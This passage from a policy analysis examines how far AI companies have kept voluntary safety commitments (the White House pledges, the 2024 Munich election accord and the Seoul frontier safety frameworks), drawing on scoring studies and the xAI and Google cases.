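| Two-company statement, 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Switch their own systems | First half of 2027 |

Both December statements are joint and use "we", but only the second gives each company its own duties. If OpenAI finishes by June 2027 and Anthropic doesn't, it will be clear that Anthropic is late. Two willing companies can evidently commit as precisely in a joint statement as they can alone.

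The two companies behind the cryptography statement had unusually good reasons to want to be held to it. A company that replaces weak encryption protects its own secrets whatever its rivals do, so neither had to worry about moving first. A company considering a pause does have to worry about that, because its rivals may continue. The cryptography statement therefore doesn't show that the same two companies could agree to a dated pause just by drafting it more carefully.

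The deadline hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies have kept the promise, and it may be difficult even then. Anyone can check whether a connection to a company's website uses post-quantum encryption, but outsiders can't see how the company protects the internal systems where it keeps its models. The companies didn't define "critical systems" or give the old target date. They also said they were increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but gave no date or measure. They said they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the government, but they are withholding the exact discovery timelines, so only the government is in a position to check. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, adds that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected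 standards. There may be good security reasons for this secrecy, but it means the public has to take much of the statement on trust.

The text mentions no penalty for being late. What it does have is a date that a journalist can put in a calendar.

### Letters as campaigning

Defenders of open letters can fairly reply that most were never meant to be promises. A letter that calls for a law is campaigning, and should be judged by whether it changes minds or policy. The institute and the centre both said as much when they wrote of creating common knowledge. The purpose is even clearer in a more recent petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, whose organisers ask the public to back a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

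There is some evidence that open letters reach politicians. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament, less than four months after its release. A politician of her rank would probably have found it much harder to raise human extinction without the statement's well-known signatories behind her. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier, so the statement can't have prompted that proposal.

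The evidence from 2026 is more suggestive but less clear. That September, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in AI development. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions. The leaders' call came two months after *Pacing the Frontier* and used some of its vocabulary. The employees may have influenced the leaders, or both may have been reacting to the same rapid progress.

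In a poll the Future of Life Institute released alongside the superintelligence statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll measured opinion at the launch, so it can't show that the statement changed anyone's mind. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed up the poll by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from subtracting the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so it would include anyone with no opinion.

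The letters have had at least a little success as campaigning. Their vagueness may have helped, since a statement that commits nobody is easier for a rival chief executive to sign and for a politician to quote. But such a statement cannot be used to hold a company to anything.

### What signing obliges a lab leader to do

At least one signatory, Musk, has had to answer questions under oath about the pause letter. When his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in California in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he hadn't disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of others had signed it. In his deposition he had said, "I signed it, as many people did, to urge caution with AI development."

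Both answers rely on the number of other signatories, which is close to a textbook case of diffusion of responsibility. The claim that the letter was non-binding is correct. A lawyer questioned Musk and he had to reply, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but the case was about whether OpenAI had promised to remain a non-profit, not whether Musk had lived up to the letter. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised it would stay a non-profit forever.

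Signing still seems to create some duty, if only to act consistently. Musk called on all AI labs not to train models beyond GPT-4 while he was starting a lab himself. If xAI had trained such a model that summer, he would have done what he had publicly asked everyone else not to do. He could have replied that the signatories wanted a pause that included "all key actors", and that the others hadn't paused. This makes the duty look like a commitment that was contingent on competitors pausing too. The extinction statement creates even less of a duty, since a lab leader can satisfy it by continuing to believe it.

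It also matters whether a company signs or only its executive does. Amodei's signature on a letter doesn't obviously bind Anthropic, any more than Peng Zhang's binds Z.ai. Companies can sign in their own names, as OpenAI did in March 2024 when it joined dozens of firms in a letter started by the venture capitalist Ron Conway. Altman posted online that he was "excited for the spirit" of the letter, and Fortune (2024) reported no more binding statement from him.

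Letters addressed to governments need a different test. A person can campaign for a higher tax without volunteering to pay extra, and few people would call that hypocrisy unless they also lobbied against the tax. So it is fairer to ask what signatories do when a government proposes rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, after amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk said the state should probably pass it. The governor vetoed it.

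Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement, but their companies took different sides on the bill. Still, it would be hard to show that OpenAI went back on Altman's word. The company argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and someone can believe that and still think reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

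## The 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 election accord

In July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government about their own conduct. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups these under safety, security and trust. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

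Most of the promises have "companies" as their subject, as in "companies commit to" advancing research on testing and "companies making this commitment will" guard their models. The document is therefore a joint text that gives each company its own duties. Only a few parts, such as a pledge to "work with industry peers" on ways to mark AI content, depend on anyone else's help.

The eight commitments differ much more in how easily an outsider could check them. In the table, red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw.

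| Commitment | Firmest duty in the text | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red-teaming | Test every major new release, drawing on independent experts | Only what the company publishes |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | Set up or join a forum | Membership, but not what members tell each other |
| 3. Security of model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats | Almost nothing |
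| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes that cover AI systems | Most of it, since a bounty needs public rules |
| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Add a watermark or record of origin, and provide a tool to detect it | Most of it, by testing the products |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on every significant new release | Whether the report exists and what it covers |
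| 7. Research on harms to society | "Commit generally" to goals such as protecting children | Very little, as almost any effort would count |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support research and education | Very little, for the same reason |

None of the commitments has a deadline. The companies made them "immediately" and intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

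Where the July text refers to particular models, it also covers only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed as examples of that frontier. When the companies signed, these clauses therefore applied to no publicly available model. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or changes as the technology advances. If it changes, a company just behind the leader could keep releasing models without ever having to publish a report.

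The version for the second group, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), largely closes this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. But it also gives companies more discretion, since they need to give attention to each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A law firm's analysis, DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), was more favorable, crediting the commitments with "some measure of accountability" while the government worked on binding rules. That is probably fair if it means journalists and researchers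 now had a list to check companies against, as some soon did.

A year after the July signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. These bounties arguably still complied because the wording was so loose.

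Other failures were easier to identify because the wording was more specific. The White House commitments list self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as something to test for, but Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. Meta replied that it did test models for autonomous hacking, which might be a precursor to self-replication.

### Scoring the sixteen companies

The fullest assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. Commitment 7, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

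A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had deliberately disclosed by the end of 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored each company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement could be chance, since two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on roughly 50%. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. If two people with the same documents and rubric disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a journalist or a senator would struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment.

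A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The mean was 53.3% according to the results section of the paper's latest version, from October 2025, but its abstract gives 54% and other copies of the abstract give 52% or 53%.

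| Signed | Companies | Mean score | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 83.3% (OpenAI) | 36.7% (Inflection) |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 53.3% (IBM) | 36.7% (several) |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% | Apple only | Apple only |

Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting, with seven indicators, carries three and a half times as much weight as bug bounties, with two. Weighting the eight commitments equally would lower the mean to about 49%, but a few companies would still have good records and many would have poor ones.

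The seven companies in the first group agreed to the same words at the same time, yet their scores range from 36.7% for Inflection to 83.3% for OpenAI. Wording alone therefore can't explain follow-through, and something about the companies themselves must account for the gap. Wording may still matter, but the study couldn't test this because it had no comparison group of similar companies that had signed a vaguer or more collective text.

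It is harder to say which factors explain the scores. Early signatories scored higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the two groups are nearly identical. The early signatories were Inflection and the forum's six members, which took the top six places. Most of these companies are also large, and most build leading models. A sample of sixteen is too small to separate these factors. Time since signing doesn't seem to be the main one, since even the September signatories had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, although Apple had only five.

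Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the commitments. If so, part of the score reflects what companies would have done without signing. The study didn't measure what the companies were doing before July 2023, so it can't show how large that part is.

On individual indicators, companies did best where a promise suited them or required little of them. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which also helps them market the models. All also got credit for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium that a US government agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Very few documented a programme to detect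 insider threats, although such a programme is at least as specific as a report on capabilities.

Marking AI-made content had the highest average score of any commitment, 92.2%, but that figure is inflated because companies that don't make audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, which is still the highest for any commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

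### What a zero can mean

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. According to the study's abstract, they averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 66.7% each, and Anthropic was the only company whose documents indicated that it had an insider risk programme.

Even these figures are uncertain, because the same version gives an average of 22.9% in its results section and 17% elsewhere. The difference comes from how Palantir, which builds software around other companies' models, is scored. The average is 17% if Palantir is counted as failing, and 22.9% if it gets full marks because the commitment hardly applies to it.

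A more serious problem is that the study scores disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may have done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their most valuable secrets. Still, each security measure was documented by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping a thief.

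Inflection's case shows how much a company's disclosures can differ from its conduct. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done about their promises, and it later published their replies (Schrantz 2025). Inflection scored zero on weight security in the study, but it told the center that it encrypted its weights and gave access only to authorised staff who had passed extra background checks. It got full marks on watermarking, presumably because it had no audio or image models in scope, but told the center that it didn't yet have a formal watermarking system.

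Nobody has verified Inflection's account, and it came too late to affect the scores, but it suggests that some of the zeros reflect a failure to disclose work rather than a failure to do it. Other zeros seem deserved. Inflection also scored zero on outside red-teaming, and 18 months after signing, it told the Brennan Center that it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models.

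A score of 1 does not prove good conduct either. OpenAI satisfied all three red-teaming indicators, yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed internal testing of its GPT-4o model into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the newspaper. The study's rules excluded that kind of evidence. OpenAI also got credit for its bug bounty, which Stein-Perlman had criticised in 2024 for leaving out problems with the models themselves. Either OpenAI had changed the programme or it was interpreted differently in the two assessments.

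Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other actions worked against it. They doubted that such general commitments mean much.

OpenAI's lead over Apple is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has documented far more of what it promised. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI has done more, and even weaker evidence that it did more because of the commitments.

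### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend first that future commitments be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company has reached it. Such precision would have spared the researchers much of the work of inventing criteria for phrases like "advancing privacy".

They also want commitments to fit the company. All sixteen signed essentially the same list, but a company that trains no models has few model weights to protect. Palantir told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments "were structured to address" the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and that this wasn't its business. It said it had tried to follow their spirit. That may well be true, but it gives outsiders very little to check, and it is unclear why Palantir signed a list that mostly didn't apply to it.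 A joint text that listed separate duties for each company, or each kind of company, would remove this excuse.

The last recommendation is public verification. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that explains what they have changed because of each commitment. In 2023 the administration said only that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". This made the White House a possible forum in Bovens's sense, but it had no fixed occasion for asking questions and no penalty for a bad answer.

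Companies' self-reports would need a common standard. Meta counted its public documentation as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty but did not make clear whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic has come closest to what the researchers want, with a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and matches them to its actions.

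### The Munich election accord

The next large joint promise came in 2024, when more than forty countries were due to hold elections and many people feared widespread fake recordings of candidates. On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies announced an accord against such deception. They included Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap, TikTok and X (UPI, 2024), and the total later rose to 27. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that the companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions".

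The wording of the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) is more collective than that of the White House commitments. The signatories write as "we", describe the protection of elections as "a shared responsibility" and call on "all of society" to help. They then "commit to the following steps through 2024". In brief, the eight steps are to:

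1. develop technology for identifying AI-made content and tracing its origin
2. assess their models for the risk of election deception
3. seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms
4. seek to deal with it appropriately
5. share good practice and tools across the industry
6. be open with the public about what they are doing
7. keep talking to outside experts and civil society groups
8. support public education

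Although the commitments are written as "we", each company would have to carry out most of them itself. The accord is therefore partly a collective pledge and partly a joint text with individual duties, and its verbs make it hard to enforce. A platform that promises to be "seeking to detect" fakes keeps its promise even if it finds none. The signatories also agreed to act "in line with their own policies and practices", so the companies with the weakest policies committed to the least. The accord did not cover models meant mainly for business customers.

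The accord's commitments run "through 2024", after which companies may stop. That date isn't a deadline, because activities like "supporting", "continuing" and "working toward" are never complete.

In 2024, the Brennan Center complained that the pledges were "entirely unenforceable" and included no way to measure progress. Just Security, a law and policy site, contrasted the accord's loose examples of transparency with the Santa Clara Principles, which specify what social media companies should disclose, including figures on how often they enforce their rules.

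### Who answered, and to whom

The Brennan Center published its review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, in February 2025. By then the signatories had had three chances to report on their progress. Mark Warner, who then chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to them in May 2024. Updates appeared on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories in December.

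The reviewers rated each company on each commitment as having met it, partly met it, or failed to report or make progress. They left out commitments that did not apply to a company. Arm, for example, designs computer processors and does not run a social network. They used each company's best rating from the three rounds. They accepted what the companies told them without checking, so the results are, if anything, generous.

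About 85% of the signatories gave Warner some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only twelve answered the Brennan Center. Six companies responded in all three rounds: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments, even though one of the eight was openness with the public.

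Companies may be more willing to answer a senator than a non-profit because a senator can call hearings and write laws, but the two requests also differed in timing and content. Warner wrote before most of the year's big elections, including the American one, while the Brennan Center wrote a week before Christmas, when they were over. The Brennan Center also asked for developments beyond what companies had already reported, and some may have had nothing to add. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, replied within hours, mainly to point to an update it had published in October.

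The answers varied in quality as much as in number. Google told Senator Warner about specific projects, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X told him that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but didn't explain what those teams did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence that it worked with others, without describing anything it had contributed. The Brennan Center judged that many companies gained goodwill by signing and never had to account for what they did next.

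The review has the same weakness as the White House study, since its lowest rating covers both companies that did nothing and companies that reported nothing. The two averages also can't be compared to learn whether companies did better under commitments worded with "we" or with "companies". The 66.4% average is the share of commitments that companies mentioned in their replies, while the 53.3% average is the share of indicators for which they had published evidence.

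Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reported comparatively well in both reviews. This is further reason to think that a company's size, staff and disclosure habits matter more than the document's wording, though these companies may just be better at writing reports.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show whether any company kept the accord, because a company that did nothing would have seen the same result. The companies' precautions may have helped, or the threat may have been smaller than people feared.

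For any future accord, the reviewers recommend detailed reporting rules, a bigger role for civil society groups and more scrutiny from journalists and academics. They also propose that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of outside experts. This resembles Thompson's idea of appointing overseers in advance. A company can replace an auditor it hires alone, but an auditor that 27 companies pay jointly would depend much less on any one of them. The accord instead had a convener, the Munich Security Conference, which coordinated the signatories and organised discussions, including a round table in February 2025. That work is very different from assessing whether the signatories kept their promises.

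### The White House pledges after the change of president

The election accord expired at the end of 2024. By their own terms, the White House commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues replaced them, so they did not end when Joe Biden's administration, which had secured them, left office on 20 January 2025. Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments "were not undone".

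Several companies described their progress to the Brennan Center in the last days before the handover. On 17 January, Google went through all eight commitments and gave examples for each. Palantir wrote the same day that it had been "proud to sign" and still believed it had a part to play. Neither company suggested that the commitments were about to lapse.

Amazon missed the deadline and replied on 28 January, eight days into the new presidency. Schrantz wrote that the company continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments", and mentioned red-teaming, rewards for outside researchers and invisible watermarks on images and video. Amazon was therefore still willing to associate itself with the pledges after the administration that had asked for them left office.

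Amazon's reply is less informative about the commitments. The Brennan Center had asked for an answer to each numbered commitment, but Amazon sent a general statement. On security, Amazon described at length how its cloud service protects customers' data. It didn't mention who inside the company can access the weights of its own models, although it had promised the White House that it would control that access.

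## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments set a deadline for companies to produce something, unlike the White House commitments and the election accord. Sixteen organisations agreed to them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and each undertook to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies signed three days before it began. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

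*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says the commitments were inspired by safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In Seoul, many of their competitors promised to write frameworks too. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), acknowledged criticism that the commitments were voluntary, but thought it significant that both Chinese and American companies had joined.

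The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It will also describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If nothing can keep the risks below the thresholds, it will not develop or deploy the model. The remaining paragraphs cover research, internal responsibility, openness to the public and the role of outsiders. The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices", which is essentially the eight White House commitments in the same order.

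Because the Commitments are a joint text with individual duties, a missing framework is easy to spot. The duty to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company assesses the remaining risk itself and chooses its own threshold, with government input only "as appropriate". A company could set its threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. It may also keep details from the public if they are too sensitive.

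The commitments also leave unclear how firm the duty to hold back a model is. Signatories may change the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV. A company could therefore argue that it may revise even this promise if it gives its reasons. A critic could answer that only the methods may change, because "commit not to develop or deploy" describes a result. Nobody is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

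### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of that December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts the same twelve and names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

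The remaining two companies, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list, presumably because whatever they had published fell short of a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) does not count it as meeting the commitment, and says that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, failed to do so.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gathered the public versions of every framework and found that, in September 2026, still only twelve companies had published one. The dates it records also show which companies met the deadline.

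| Signatory | First framework | At the Paris deadline | Latest version by September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Had one before Seoul | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Had one before Seoul | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Had one before Seoul | April 2026 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | On time | July 2026 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | On time | Original |
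| Meta | 3 February 2025 | On time | April 2026 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | On time | Original |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | On time | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | On time | Original |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Draft only | June 2026 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Last day of the summit | Original |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | Six days late | Original |
| IBM, Samsung | No full framework | Missed | None |
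| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | Missed | None |

Twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60%, have published frameworks. Three of the twelve had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can't have caused those companies to write their first ones. Excluding them leaves nine out of seventeen, or 53%. Magic also published its framework seven months before it signed, and excluding it as well leaves eight out of sixteen, or 50%.

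Google arguably belongs in the count, because Google DeepMind published its first framework only four days before the Seoul announcement and may have done so because the announcement was coming. Including Google would raise the figure only from 50% to 53%.

The publication dates are better evidence than the totals that the commitment had an effect. Six companies published a framework or a draft between 3 and 11 February 2025, almost nine months after Seoul and within days of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Nvidia followed on 17 February, and no other signatory has published its first framework since. The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were willing to publish, and to have stopped working once it passed.

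All twelve companies that have published frameworks signed the commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, neither signed nor published a framework. This fits the view that signing led companies to publish, but companies already willing to write a framework were probably also more willing to sign. Signing also did not guarantee publication, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline and have not published a framework.

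Cohere, Naver and G42 all published something, even though they aren't usually counted among the leading developers. This weakens an argument that some of the missing companies could make, that they have nothing to write a framework about because they no longer build frontier models as the text defines them. A company that thought the commitments didn't apply to it could also have declined to sign them.

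Sources can conflict even on whether a company has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published one and was implementing it. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) then stated that the company "has no published framework". The later entry is probably right, since neither Stelling and colleagues nor Zhu found one.

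### What is in the frameworks

The Seoul text calls for frameworks that contain capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. According to METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, nine have thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three, and they belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

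| Standard | All twenty signatories | Without the three that had frameworks before Seoul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published a framework by September 2026 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Published it before the Paris summit opened | 9 of 20 (45%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Framework had thresholds and both halting conditions in December 2025 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |

Cohere's framework appears on the lists even though it differs considerably from the Seoul text. It focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It includes security measures and deployment safeguards, but METR found no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything.

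Several groups have graded the frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, was the first to do so specifically for Seoul, releasing a tracker in February 2025 that rates each signatory. The announcement, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, still credits many companies with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons. Tyler Johnston, who runs the project, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and said it was time for every signatory to follow through.

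Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, made the most detailed assessment. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. G42 came third with 24%, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

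The median score of 18% is low partly because the standard is very demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, and the researchers describe the benchmark as aspirational. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already shown they can do. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

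The Seoul text includes the principle that outsiders should be able to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. But in the study's ratings, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework, saying they "offer important flexibility". That flexibility may be sensible while the science is young, but it makes it very hard to show that Microsoft has crossed a threshold.

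Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. Zhu traced 306 significant changes to existing commitments across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. About 75% of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu used AI models for much of the classification, and no second person independently checked it, though other AI models classified a sample similarly. The 75% figure also excludes 173 new commitments, so a framework could have grown longer while many of its original commitments became weaker.

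A company can weaken its safety framework without violating the Seoul commitments. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing any model the company rated "high" risk. The 2026 version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate", and Meta disclosed the change. The Seoul commitments forbid deployment only when safeguards can't reduce the risk enough, so the new rule is consistent with them.

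Meta made a quieter but more troubling edit in March 2025, less than two months after publishing its framework. It replaced the file without changing the version number and deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models covered. The framework therefore no longer applied to models that merely matched the frontier, though Meta had promised in Seoul to cover models that "match or exceed" it.

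A panel of seven experts graded companies' safety frameworks for the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Mistral, the two signatories in the index without a published framework, got a D- and an F. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, got the same two grades, so among these four companies, signing without publishing a framework made no visible difference to the grades.

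The panel also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Whether these changes also breach the Seoul text depends on whether paragraph IV is a fixed promise or an approach that may evolve.

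These grades don't measure whether companies do what their frameworks describe. In November 2025 the institute had recorded how far companies had implemented their frameworks, but it relied on the companies' own reports. It listed only Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs. xAI's conduct that year makes its self-assessment hard to accept.

### xAI's overdue framework

xAI published a document headed "draft" on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and a second draft ten days later with one significant change. Whether a draft counts as "publishing a safety framework" is debatable. It was public and included numerical thresholds, but a company can disown a draft more easily than a finished policy.

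xAI then set itself a second deadline by saying that it would publish an updated version within three months. It published nothing in May, and the final version appeared on 20 August, about three months late. No government or rival had imposed the date. It came from xAI's own document, so the company couldn't blame a misunderstanding among signatories or complain that the task was unreasonable.

The delay mattered because xAI released a major new model, Grok 4, in July. Stelling and colleagues report that it came without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's tests and limitations, even though xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results. They also report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published a month later, omitted those thresholds.

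This is probably the closest any signatory has come to a demonstrable breach of the central Seoul promise, but it doesn't quite prove one. The promise concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, while the test scores measure the model's capabilities. xAI could also argue that a draft never bound it. An outsider can show that the company released a model with capabilities above its published limits and then dropped the limits, but not that the remaining risk was intolerable by xAI's own standard.

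Later versions of xAI's framework were no firmer. The December 2025 version still had a numerical condition for deployment, but the bar was low: a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June 2026 version replaced this condition with a general statement that xAI would decide whether each risk was acceptable.

The evidence against xAI is much clearer on the Seoul signatories' promise to explain changes in their approach, "including their reasons, through public updates". Zhu looked for changelogs, announcements or any other account of xAI's four revisions and found none. The other six companies that revised their frameworks all published some account of the changes, although many of these accounts left a great deal out.

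xAI did eventually publish a finished framework, and critics who kept pointing to the missed date may have helped. But European rules that call for such a framework also began to apply in August 2025, so public pressure may not have been the main reason. The company faced no penalty under the Seoul commitments. In the 2026 index it fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade overall. The reviewers found that no procedure connected its thresholds to its decisions about deployment, which is precisely what paragraph IV of the Seoul text requires.

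### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller account of its testing after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that people had been using the model for weeks before Google publicly explained its testing.

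Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told *Time* that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. The spokesperson added that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

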